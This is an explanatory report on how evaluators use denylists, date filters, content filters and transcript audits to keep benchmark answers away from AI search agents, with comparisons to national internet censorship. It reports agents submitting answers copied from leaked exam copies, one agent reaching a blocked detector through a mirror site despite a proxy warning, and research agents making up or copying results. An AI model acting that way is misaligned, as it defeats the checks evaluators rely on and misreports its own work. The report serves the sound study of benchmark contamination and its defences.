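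A denylist can itself give away an answer. Suppose the observatory's site has a separate page for each year, and the examiners block only the page for 1887. An agent that tries every page will get a single refusal, and that refusal points to the answer. The examiners could hide the year by blocking all the yearly pages, but the agent might need some of those for other questions. Error messages can also help agents avoid repeated attempts. Murphy's lookup tool returns one for blocked sites so that the agent learns not to try them again.

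The remaining problem is wrong dates. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Such errors don't directly affect a denylist, which filters by address, but they would matter if an operator also filtered by date. Scale AI's experiment with search agents, covered in the next section, included a date cutoff. El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or frozen snapshots (fixed collections of stored pages), but they didn't test either.

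### What the order of results gives away

A search engine can leak information even if every page it returns is old and unchanged. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search limited to 2022 still uses today's ranking system. So pages that became important later may rank higher than they would have at the time.

A search for "wuhan" with a cutoff in December 2018, a year before the pandemic began, returned results that prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. A search for "October 7" with a cutoff before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the Hamas attack that made the date famous came in 2023. A search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022 returned a fan-forum discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a little-known 14-year-old footballer, among the top five results. A comparison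 search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned largely unremarkable results that didn't mention the battle.

Paleka and colleagues call the link to later events a strong hypothesis. They had no record of how the engine would have ranked those pages at the time, and they chose the examples by hand.

*A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) supports the general idea with a controlled experiment. It tested a search system that stored other queries and used them to rank results from a collection of old material. When related queries arrived close together, storing just ten later ones raised recall, the share of relevant items the system found, by 0.65 to 1.36 percentage points. The effect is small, but it came entirely from the later queries, because the collection stayed the same.

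Something similar could happen with a denylist. Search engines commonly use links between sites to rank pages. If exam-answers.example links to the observatory's 1887 yearbook, the link could move the yearbook up the results even after the examiners have removed the answer site from them. Neither of these studies tested this, and one link might make no difference. If it did, a filter on the search results would still leave the yearbook in place, because it is a permitted page.

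### Blocking that comes too late

Some systems block text after sending it. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines five Chinese chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In March 2025, the researchers asked each one 80 politically sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and did this five times. They decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's servers to compare what arrived with what appeared on the screen.

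The chatbots blocked some questions at the input stage. In other cases, Kimi, DeepSeek and Baidu-Chat searched the web and then refused to answer, but by then the links they had found were already on the user's machine. Kimi did this 121 times. Across all its searches, Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question, compared with about 5 for Qwen.

All five also blocked some answers while writing them or afterward. The servers sent the text in pieces and replaced it on the screen only if a filter flagged it. Asked who leads China, Qwen sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only an error message. On average, the interrupted answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were nearly as long as their normal ones. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer and displayed only part of it.

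The chatbots have changed since then, but the mistake is easy to repeat in a tool for agents. Most people look only at the screen, whereas agent software usually works with the data it receives. If a search tool sends the Varnholt snippet and then a notice that the result is blocked, the agent has already received the year.

Search can also reach sites that a national filter blocks. Ablove and colleagues looked at the ten domains each chatbot linked to most often, 33 in all. Seven of the 33, including Wikipedia and The New York Times, were inaccessible in mainland China. The researchers didn't run their tests from mainland China, so users there may have received different links.

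### Removing results before the model reads them

The obvious fix is to filter both search results and page fetches before any text reaches the model. Pang and colleagues built such a filter, which blocks sites known to host benchmarks, as well as addresses that contain a benchmark's name. It applies the same rules to search queries and their results.

They examined five search agents and found benchmark leaks in 2.1% to 11.2% of their runs. The agent with the highest rate, Agents-A1, got 91.6% of the affected questions right without the defences and 46.5% with them. Its score on the whole test fell from 63.4% to 58.3%. The defences also restricted access to local files, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the search filter. Because the filter checks for known sites and names, it could miss an answer sheet posted on an unlisted site under an ordinary title.

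Murphy's forecasting agent uses the Brave search engine's date filter, and its search and lookup tools both block addresses likely to reveal the outcome. A second model then reads each search result and drops any that contain information from after the cutoff. To check this filter, Murphy had a third model review 2,272 results.

| Reviewer's verdict | Results kept | Results dropped |
|---|---|---|
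| Clean | 1,354 | 577 |
| Leak | 21 | 320 |

By this count, the filter caught 94% of the leaks, and only 1.5% of the remaining results contained leaks. That is far better than a date filter alone, but the leaks it missed still affected 14 of the 76 questions (18%) for which the agent had searched the web. The filter also removed 30% of the clean results.

The reviewer made mistakes too. It counted one page as a leak because a link title was dated three days after the cutoff, although the page itself contained nothing from after the cutoff. Murphy suggests that a stronger filtering model would do better but cost more.

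Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, checked how models used the text they found. They split the explanation for each forecast into claims, looked up when each claim became public, and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. They used 827 questions whose outcomes came after the knowledge cutoffs of all three models, so any leak had to come from search. With date-filtered search, leaked claims made up 16.7% to 18.5% of the weighted reasoning. When a checker removed the leaked claims and allowed only approved ones into the final forecast, the share fell to between 2.7% and 4.2%. Without search, it was at most 0.6%.

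Checking each claim can miss a leak, because the leak can affect which claims a model chooses. A model that has read the outcome could defend it using only facts that were public before the cutoff, all of which would pass. Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem with removing whole articles. If an article pointed to the wrong outcome before it was updated, removing it prevents the leak but also removes evidence that would have misled the forecaster at the time. This makes the forecaster look better than it is.

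A content filter would be harder to design for the Varnholt exam than for a forecasting test, where everything from after the cutoff is off limits. The examiners want the agent to find the year through research, but a filter that removed every mention of 1887 would also remove the observatory's own records. It might also reveal the answer if searches for 1886 and 1888 returned many pages and a search for 1887 returned none.

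## What happened when researchers gave search agents a denylist?

An operator usually can't tell whether a denylist has kept a fact from an agent. If an agent gives dangerous advice even though its operator blocked a page containing it, the agent may have learned the material from another site or in training. Benchmarks make this easier to test. The examiners know every protected fact because they have the answer key, and they can give the same agent the same questions with and without a denylist to see whether its score changes.

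They still have to distinguish leaks from research, because an agent with web access is supposed to find some answers online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI count a clue as contamination only if it derives from the test itself. On the Varnholt exam, a copy of the answer sheet would count, and so would a blog post that discusses the comet question and its answer. The observatory's yearbook would not count, even though it gives the same year.

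### What blocking one site did

Between mid-May and mid-June 2025, Han and colleagues tested three agents from the search company Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. Perplexity let developers block sites, permit only certain sites and filter by date, so the researchers could vary the restrictions. They also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. The researchers suspected that those agents' tools couldn't read Hugging Face's dataset previews.

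The agents took three tests. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions from more than a hundred fields, and SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, each of which the agents answered four times. Hugging Face restricts access to the official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, but anyone with access can upload an open copy, and several people had done so. Some had removed the canary string, a marker that helps AI developers recognise a test and keep it out of their training data.

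The researchers recorded every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if any source's URL contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test.

| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA (all four rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 84 (3.4%) | 52 (1.2%) | 42 (2.3%) |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 86 (3.4%) | 48 (1.1%) | 34 (1.9%) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 80 (3.4%) | 43 (1.0%) | 74 (4.2%) |

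This crude check missed copies on other sites and copies on Hugging Face with unexpected names. For Humanity's Last Exam, it matched the letters "hle", which also appear in "athlete", so it could have counted some unrelated pages.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 percentage points more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Pro was more than 10 points more accurate. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the exam and submitted that instead. To check whether the contaminated questions were just easier, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and gave the agents the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%.

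This is good evidence that the block kept some answers from the agents, since neither the agents nor the questions had changed. The block also revealed leakage that had not shown up in the first comparison. On GPQA, the agents had done no better on contaminated questions than on the rest, but Sonar Deep Research did worse on those questions once it lost access to Hugging Face.

Leakage raises the score on a whole test by the share of contaminated questions multiplied by the accuracy gained on them. If the 15% drop means percentage points, leakage from Hugging Face added about half a point (0.034 × 15) to a score on Humanity's Last Exam. Han and colleagues argue that small differences matter on that exam because the leading models had similar scores. OpenAI's o3, for example, was 2.2 points ahead of o4-mini.

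### Why search still helped after the block

The researchers also ran all three tests under five conditions. GPQA scores barely changed, which suggests that the models could answer most of its questions without the web. Scores on the other two tests differed clearly between conditions.

| Condition | What the agent could retrieve | Score on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything the search returned | Highest |
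| No search | Nothing | Much lower: for Sonar Deep Research, about a third of the default on Humanity's Last Exam and less than half on SimpleQA |
| Site blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | Slightly below the default |
| Only that site | Only Hugging Face | Well below the date-cutoff score |
| Date cutoff | Pages dated before the test's release | Below the default, but well above no search |

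With Hugging Face blocked, the agents kept most of their gains from search. Some of the remaining gain must come from legitimate research, but some may come from copies of the test on other sites. The score can't separate the two because a correct answer counts the same wherever the agent found it.

Suppose an agent scores 40% on the Varnholt exam without search, 70% with search, and 67% with search after the examiners block exam-answers.example. The 3-point drop is an estimate of how much that site had helped. The other 27 points gained from search could come from yearbooks and biographies, a mirror of the answer sheet, or both. The 3-point drop may also understate how much the agent relied on the answer sheet, because its score wouldn't fall on questions whose answers it found on a mirror after the block.

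The date cutoff partly separates research from leakage, because a page written before a test existed can't be a copy of it. Scores under the cutoff stayed well above those without search, so much of the benefit was probably legitimate. The difference between the default and cutoff scores is harder to interpret, because later pages include copies and discussions of the test but also new research that an agent could properly use. Perplexity's filter also relies on the dates that pages supply, and it can let through pages without one.

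People who write test questions often take them from the web, so a page older than the test may already contain a question and its answer. Han and colleagues conclude only that leakage may extend beyond Hugging Face. They recommend combining several filters with audits, because blocking a set of URLs isn't enough.

### Answers on exam-preparation sites

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leakage across the wider web. They gave 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks to Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent from Alibaba, which also had researchers on the study. They left all sites unblocked, examined what the agent retrieved, and divided the leaks into three kinds.

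The mildest form of leakage is metadata leakage, in which the search results include a web address associated with a benchmark or with exam questions. In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the wording of the question or its source passage, but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, it retrieves the question and the correct answer together.

The researchers found the mildest kind by comparing web addresses with a list of patterns. They found the second by measuring the longest stretch of text a page shared with the question. For the third, they had another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, check whether the page both contained long passages copied from the question and gave the question's answer. The table covers only this third kind.

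| Benchmark | Questions | Explicit answer found | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
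| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |

MedMCQA takes its questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams, and students have been sharing these questions for years. The researchers' patterns cover flashcard and homework sites such as Quizlet and Course Hero, the document-sharing site Scribd, sites for exam candidates, Facebook pages and a research paper that reproduced test questions. In one example, the agent took an answer from the homework site Chegg and abandoned its own reasoning. A rule that blocked only Hugging Face would miss all of these sources.

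Many of these pages may not be copies of the benchmark. If a site posted an entrance exam in 2015 and researchers later built a benchmark from the same exam, the site's answers don't come from the benchmark. Such pages fall outside Han and colleagues' strict definition, but they let an agent skip the reasoning just as effectively. Wang and colleagues' definition includes material that closely overlaps with the test. A date cutoff just before the benchmark's release wouldn't remove these older pages either.

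The study also found that a suspicious address is weak evidence of cheating. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions where such an address appeared in its results, possibly because harder questions led to more searches and so more chances of a match. The patterns also included common words such as "question" and "test", which appear in many harmless addresses.

Finding an explicit answer made much more difference. On MedMCQA, the agent's tentative answer was correct 19% of the time just before it read a page stating the answer and 79% of the time one step later. The first figure is low partly because the researchers counted a missing tentative answer as wrong. Sometimes the page listed the options in a different order, which misled the agent for a step or two before it corrected itself.

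Wang and colleagues report that leakage raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 of those questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no suspicious address (20.8%). The comparison is weak because the two groups contain different questions. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which would have added just 2 points even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong.

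Explicit answers may have raised the score slightly more on MedMCQA. The agent got about 95% of the 507 questions with leaked answers right, compared with 84% of the 934 for which it found only suspicious addresses. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaked answers raised the overall score by about 2.5 points.

An agent can also retrieve many answers without scoring much higher. The researchers gave Google's Gemini Deep Research the first 100 MedQA questions, and for 60 of them it visited a page containing both the question and the answer. But it scored 97% with search off and 99% with search on. If examiners had blocked all those pages and looked only at the score, they would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that no answers had leaked.

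Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, probably because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, instead of the general web. It leaked much more often on PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed abstracts. Wang and colleagues give its leakage rate there as 78% in one place and 65 questions out of 100 in another. Either way, limiting an agent to selected sources does little to prevent leaks if the test was built from one of them.

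### How long the lists have become

Evaluators now block far more than one site. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2026, it applied a 27-entry denylist to both the search and fetch tools. The filter removes slashes from the URL and each entry, converts them to lower case, and blocks the URL if it contains any entry. The entry for huggingface.co therefore blocks the whole site, and it should also block archived copies whose URLs include the original address.

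Some of the 27 entries cover whole sites, including Hugging Face and the study sites Studocu and Course Hero. Others cover single pages, including one post on X, one discussion on the forum Hacker News, one document on Scribd and several blog posts. Two research papers need three entries each, because the archive that hosts them has separate addresses for the abstract, the PDF and the web version. Hardly anyone would think to block a particular post on X in advance, so Anthropic's staff probably added some of these entries after finding the pages in an agent's records.

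*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) needed an even longer denylist to hide the methods from just five research papers. Each task gives an agent the code and data from a recent paper but removes the paper's new method. The agent has to invent its own method that beats the older ones. To protect the missing methods, the researchers blocked 160 URLs that could reveal them, about 32 per paper.

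| Type of page | URLs blocked |
|---|---|
| arXiv, the main public archive of such papers | 57 |
| Mirrors and archives | 31 |
| Official conference proceedings | 21 |
| Authors' and project pages | 19 |
| GitHub | 16 |
| Academic search and listing sites | 16 |

The researchers also limited the search engine to pages from before a date in late 2024. They describe both the denylist and the date limit as features of the web search tool. But the agents also had a command line with web access and a key to an academic service from which they could download papers. If the restrictions covered only the search tool, an agent could have reached the papers in other ways.

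Garikaparthi and colleagues needed a way to look for leaks that didn't rely on scores, because an agent that had secretly read the original paper might have scored no better than one that hadn't. In a separate experiment, they gave agents a short description of each missing method. On a task about teaching an image classifier new categories without making it forget old ones, the agent with the description reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the best ordinary run and 88.0% for the original paper. Knowing the idea didn't help much because the agent struggled to implement it.

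### Auditing transcripts after a run

Researchers can also read an agent's transcript, the record of everything it searched for, opened, ran and wrote. CAISI had tested too many models on too many benchmarks to review every transcript by hand, so it used language models as reviewers, as it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. It also warns that checking a few transcripts at random may miss rare behaviour such as cheating.

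*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, October 2026) contains the most informative audit of a denylist so far. The paper tested whether agents can find efficient ways to process millions of similar items. In one task, an agent had ten hours to judge whether a person or a language model wrote each of 5.6 million documents. Agents could use the internet to download software and models, but all their traffic went through a proxy.

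The proxy blocked pages with the correct labels for the items. It also blocked AI models that others had trained on those labels, since such a model can reproduce many of the answers without containing the answer key as text. When an agent requested a blocked page, the proxy returned a message that the resource was prohibited and that the agent should not try to get around the block.

The researchers called their list extensive but didn't assume it was complete. They had a judge model, GLM 5.3 Flash, audit all 60 runs, using the transcripts, the proxy's logs, the files each agent left behind and the correct labels. The judge found 59 runs clean and one contaminated.

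In the contaminated run, the agent was working on detecting AI-written text and downloaded a detector trained partly on the task's benchmark. Hugging Face was blocked, so the agent got the detector from a mirror on ModelScope, another model-sharing site, and said so in its final summary. Sonthalia and colleagues then added to the blocklist, repeated the run and used the new result.

The score alone would not have exposed this run. The agent scored 0.857, below the 0.925 that Claude Opus 5 reached in a clean run, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The run was unusually easy to identify because the agent named its source in its own summary.

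Some of the 59 clean runs may also have involved leaks that got past the proxy. The judge's instructions allowed it to call a run clean if the agent had obtained the labels, or a model trained on them, but had certainly not used them in its final answers. That rule is sensible for deciding whether a score is fair, but it leaves out leaks that didn't affect the answers.

Anthropic found leaks that its denylist and first audit had both missed. In that audit of the Humanity's Last Exam results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flagged possible leaks, then staff reviewed the flagged transcripts and marked confirmed cases as wrong. An improved detection system later found three more leaks, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

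The improved system also found 11 leaks in a multi-agent version of BrowseComp. This time Anthropic added the leaking pages to its denylist and reran the 11 questions. The agents still got eight right, so they apparently hadn't needed the leaks for most of those questions. The overall score fell from 86.8% to 86.6%. In the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three leaked answers as wrong without rerunning the questions. That takes less work than a rerun, but it may unfairly penalize an agent that could have found the answers without the leaks.

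Audits can catch problems that have nothing to do with websites and that a denylist therefore couldn't prevent. For example, CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to one hacking challenge in a configuration file that accidentally included it. In ResearchGym, an inspection agent based on GPT-5 flagged 11 runs as suspicious, not counting the examples researchers had planted to test it. The main kinds of cheating it found were copying results from other runs, combining results from incompatible settings and making up results.

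Audits can miss cheating too. Garikaparthi and colleagues confirmed by hand that every run flagged as suspicious involved real cheating, but they warn that the inspection agent may have missed some. Wang and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on 160 Medbullets questions. Everything it flagged was a real leak, but it found only 83% of the leaks the humans found. Because the judge looked for pages that repeated the question almost word for word, it would also have missed a page that gave the answer in different words.

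The Hugging Face results show that blocking a known source can remove measurable leakage. It is much harder to show that nothing else is leaking, even with a perfect auditor. Sonthalia and colleagues ran a further experiment with looser budgets, and the judge found all 21 runs clean. But if each run independently had a 10% chance of leaking, there would still be an 11% chance (0.9²¹) of seeing no leaks.

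A clean audit can also go out of date, because people, sometimes including the researchers themselves, keep uploading new copies. Han and colleagues warn that publishing an agent's search logs can spread test questions and answers to new places. They asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam on Hugging Face to be removed or restricted, then published the complete logs of their own experiments on the same site so that others could check their work.

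## What does a longer denylist cost?

Examiners who rely on a denylist have to keep adding to it because new copies of a benchmark keep appearing. A longer list usually reduces underblocking (permitting pages that the filter should refuse) but tends to increase overblocking (refusing pages that the agent should be able to read). *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) traces both errors to imperfect matching rules and to incomplete or outdated lists, and counts staff and equipment as a further cost.

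### Stricter filters in schools and libraries

In 2000 the US Congress made some federal funding for schools and libraries depend on installing software that blocks pornography. To measure how often such software also blocks health information, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues imitated a teenager's searches in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002). They ran 24 searches on health topics and 6 for pornography, and sorted the results into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. Then they tested seven filtering products on these sites, each at two or three levels of strictness.

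| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

If we apply these averages to the search results, moving from the loosest setting to the moderate one blocks about 15 more pornographic sites and 89 more health sites, or about 6 health sites for each pornographic one. Moving from the moderate setting to the strictest blocks about 5 more pornographic sites and 469 more health sites, or roughly 90 health sites for each pornographic one. Rounding makes the second ratio very uncertain, but it is clearly much higher than the first.

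The setting mattered more than the product. At the loosest setting, the products blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of the health sites. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), the health foundation's summary of the study, concluded that filters could block pornography without blocking much health information, unless they were on the strictest setting.

The losses were uneven, though. Even at the loosest setting, the products blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in searches for terms such as "safe sex", "condoms" and "gay". According to The Advocate (2002), the blocked sites included one on sexually transmitted diseases from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These sites share a vocabulary with pornography, so a filter is more likely to confuse the two. For the same reason, a content filter for the Varnholt exam would probably block the observatory's own records.

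### Harmless sites on the list

Some overblocking comes from simple mistakes. Citizen Lab's 2013 investigation *Smartfilter* found more than 100 harmless sites that the American product SmartFilter had classified as pornography. Saudi Arabia and Etisalat, one of the two main internet providers in the United Arab Emirates, used SmartFilter's categories, so their users couldn't open the sites of the Salvation Army in Houston, a Lutheran church or a jazz institute in Tucson. Citizen Lab checked only a small part of the web, so its count doesn't give an error rate.

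In most cases Citizen Lab couldn't tell what had caused the mistake, but some domain names contained a suspicious string of letters, such as AgainstPornography.org and BigHornBasinSFW.org. The second belonged to a hunting and fishing group and happened to contain "nsfw" ("not suitable for work"). Other domains had changed hands. Citizen Lab looked up the history of six whose names suggested they might once have hosted pornography, and three of them had.

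Anthropic's filter for Humanity's Last Exam also matches strings within URLs, so an entry that is too short could cause the same problem.

### Useful and protected pages on one host

Even a correct entry can block too much if it covers a host that many sites share. In 2006, for example, Pakistan blocked Blogspot over a single blog. In 2012 it banned YouTube over a film, and Nabi reports that the ban also disrupted Google's Maps, Drive, Play Store and Analytics because they shared IP addresses with YouTube. In 2008, Pakistan's attempt to block some YouTube videos disrupted internet routing and made the site unreachable for much of the world for two hours.

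Dornseif cites Benjamin Edelman's finding that, by then, more than 87% of domains used hosting that lets several sites share an address. Dornseif adds that a censor can't reliably learn which sites are at an address unless the hosting company helps.

The most recent figures come from Spain, where internet providers block IP addresses during football matches to stop pirated broadcasts. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by OONI, a nonprofit that measures censorship, combines volunteers' connection tests from January to June 2026 with a scan of 9.2 million popular domains. OONI found that blocking 4 to 20 addresses often cut off more than 400,000 domains within the same hour. Over the six months, the blocks affected 554,507 domains, about 6% of those scanned, including the sites of Amnesty International in Ireland and the Australian Senate.

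| Hosting company | Blocked addresses | Domains affected | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | 3 |

The number of entries on a denylist is a poor guide to how much legitimate content it blocks. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of the IP addresses on the blocklists it examined hosted only one domain, and concluded that the best lists cause little collateral damage.

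The number of useful sites a denylist blocks can also jump as the list grows. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) estimated which websites a censor would lose by blocking whole networks to stop Snowflake, which uses volunteers' proxies to get people past censorship. By listing 5% of the networks where the researchers saw proxies, the censor could block more than half of the proxies. It would also block about 3.5% of the million most popular sites, but none of the top hundred. The losses rose abruptly once the list included major cloud companies such as Amazon. Over 80% of the proxies were on the networks of home internet providers, which had few websites. Most of the websites were on hosting companies' networks, along with under 15% of the proxies.

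Copies of the Varnholt answer sheet probably differ in the same way. The examiners can block a student's personal site and the agent will lose almost nothing useful, but blocking GitHub would also cut off software and data that the agent may need.

### All of a site or none of it

Censors used to avoid some of this damage by blocking single pages. The spread of https made that harder because it hides which page on a site a user is requesting. In August 2015, Russia's media regulator blacklisted one Reddit page. Meduza's *This is how Russian Internet censorship works* (2015) reported that about a third of the country's internet providers couldn't block a single page on an https site, so several million people would lose access to all of Reddit. The regulator removed the entry a day later, saying that Reddit itself had agreed to block the page. Later that month, the regulator objected to a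 Wikipedia article on making charas, a form of hashish. According to SC Magazine's *Russia moves to block Wikipedia, HTTPs stands in the way*, encryption again prevented providers from blocking only the article.

Clark, Faris and colleagues (2017), in *The Shifting Landscape of Global Internet Censorship*, tested 45 countries and found filtering in 26. Where sites had adopted https, governments had to either allow a whole platform or block all of it. Iran, which had blocked selected Wikipedia pages, now allowed all of them, and Saudi Arabia did the same with Twitter. Turkey blocked all of Wikipedia, citing https as a reason, and Egypt blocked the publishing platform Medium.

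Agent operators can usually see the full URL, but a tool that compares only domains, as Anthropic's fetch tool does, leaves them with the same choice as the Russian providers. A filter that checks the full URL can still block only the pages somebody has listed. If the examiners expect people to keep uploading the answer to GitHub, they may decide to block the whole site anyway.

### Three hosts and one answer

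Suppose the Varnholt exam has 60 questions, and somebody has posted a solution to only the comet question on a code repository, an archive of research papers and a web archive. The examiners worry about further uploads, so they block all three hosts, which together also hold much of the legitimate evidence for the exam.

| Location | Useful pages | Questions that can't be answered without it |
|---|---|---|
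| Code repository | 30 | 5 |
| Paper archive | 50 | 9 |
| Web archive | 40 | 10 |
| Rest of the web | 80 | 36 |

The block removes 120 of the 200 useful pages and makes 24 questions unanswerable through research. If an agent would normally get three-quarters of the questions right in every row, its score falls from 45 to 27, whereas the leak could have raised it by at most one point. The exam also becomes a worse test of research, because an agent can answer those 24 questions only from what the model learned in training.

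A longer denylist also blocks useful pages before it protects the answer. If the agent would find any copy left open, blocking the first two hosts removes 80 useful pages and leaves the answer reachable. Blocking the third host as well protects the answer only if there is no fourth copy.

The examiners could block some large hosts, such as translation services, without losing much evidence. An agent that reads French has little use for a translation service, although blocking one would be a serious loss for most people.

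Turkey made a similar choice in October 2016, after hackers leaked the energy minister's emails. It blocked Dropbox, GitHub and Microsoft OneDrive, according to BBC's *Turkey blocks web drives after email leak*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey restores access to Google Drive after blocking cloud storage services* adds Google Drive and Archive.org, and says that companies and public institutions could no longer reach their own files. Fox Business' *Cloud Services Blocked in Turkey After Government Email Hack* reports that Google Drive came back first, after Google complied with a removal request. Removing a page at its source avoids overblocking but requires the host's cooperation.

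The examiners could instead list the three exact URLs and lose no evidence. ResearchGym did roughly this, with 160 entries for five papers. The drawback is that someone then has to find every copy and keep the list up to date.

### Finding new pages and dropping old ones

Software can do part of the searching. In *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists*, Tang, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) looked for censored pages that nobody had listed. They extracted topics and keywords from pages on existing lists, added related topics suggested by ChatGPT and Google Trends, and searched Google for 14,450 keyword combinations. They tried to open the resulting 119,255 URLs from 11 cities and found more than 1,400 new domains that some country appeared to be blocking, mostly in China.

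The examiners could search for phrases from the answer sheet in a similar way and add what they find to the denylist. They would still have to check the results, since most of the pages Tang and colleagues found opened normally almost everywhere. An agent with a search tool can run the same searches and may reach a new copy before the examiners do.

Old lists also go out of date. Tang and colleagues started with 139,957 URLs, some from lists dating back to 2007, and only 37% still led to a working page with enough text to analyse. Nabi found that 122 of the 429 distinct entries on the 2010 Pakistani list had gone offline by 2013. In *Topics of Controversy*, Weinberg, Sharif and colleagues (2017) studied 758,191 pages from 22 lists and found that pages on sensitive topics tended to disappear sooner than others. They also describe a crackdown on pornography in Pakistan that halved consumption.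 The remaining consumption moved to sites that weren't on the blacklist, which the censors didn't update.

Even a well-funded censor can be slow to block new addresses. In *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies*, Fifield and Tsai (2016) tracked new proxies for Tor, a network that hides users' locations and helps them get around censorship. Tor's developers published the proxies' addresses in their browser's source code, where anyone could read them. For five months, Fifield and Tsai tested the proxies every 20 minutes from China, Iran and the United States. China blocked five batches of proxies 7, 2, 18, 11 and 36 days after their public release, and they saw no blocking from Iran. China never blocked four proxies that appeared only in an Android app, perhaps because its censors weren't checking that app. Even a two-day delay would be too long to protect an exam that takes an afternoon.

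Blocking addresses in a hurry can cut off unrelated sites, as it has in Italy. The country's Piracy Shield system requires internet providers to block an address within 30 minutes of a copyright holder's request, and nobody reviews the request first. *90th Minute* describes how blocking one Cloudflare address took down more than 40,000 sites in February 2024. That October, a single entry blocked Google Drive and YouTube for several hours.

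Pirate sites moved to new addresses while their old ones stayed on the blocklist. Of the 6,630 blocked domains for which Sommese and colleagues had address records, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the list. Hosting companies passed blocked addresses on to new customers, and sites blocked by accident stayed blocked for about 320 days on average. Piracy Shield also removed many older domains from its list, probably because it had reached a technical limit on their number. An examiner who uses OpenAI's search tool would likewise have to choose between keeping old entries and adding new ones after blocking 100 domains.

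### When a task can bear the cost

Much of this matters less for a sandbox, because its denylist affects only one agent's work, while a national block affects everyone in the country. If the task is narrow, most of what the list removes may be irrelevant to it. The Varnholt examiners could give the comet question to a separate agent that shares no notes with the others, and block the three hosts only for that agent, which would leave the other 59 questions unaffected. The agent could still find the year through research, because the observatory's yearbook is elsewhere on the web.

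A denylist is also easier to maintain for a short task, because a copy uploaded next week can't affect an exam that ends today. Anti-piracy campaigns use time limits too. OONI found that most Spanish providers lifted their blocks soon after each match, and Sommese and colleagues recommend blocking domains only as a last resort and only during the live event. While in place, the Spanish blocks still cut off hundreds of thousands of unrelated sites. In a sandbox, losing those sites would matter only if the agent needed them for its task.

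The reply is weaker for a general research assistant, because its operator can't predict which hosts it will need. It is weaker still if the block is meant to withhold instructions for a biological weapon, since the operator would have to keep it in place and up to date for as long as the assistant is in use.

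## If blocking works on people, will it work on agents?

Some governments have maintained national blocks for decades. People can get past the filters, yet researchers often judge them effective because most people don't try very hard. This is the best argument for denylists, but it depends on how people behave, and an agent may behave differently.

### Why most people stay behind a leaky filter

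Zittrain and Edelman made this argument about Saudi Arabia's filter in 2002. They expected its staff to keep closing loopholes, and they pointed out that experts who found new ones took a risk. The staff could review logs of requests the filter had let through, so a method that worked could still lead to an investigation later.

Zittrain and Edelman's *Empirical Analysis of Internet Filtering in China* concluded only that China's filters worked on people "who do not regularly seek to circumvent such blocking". The study tested only pages, so its conclusion about users was a judgement.

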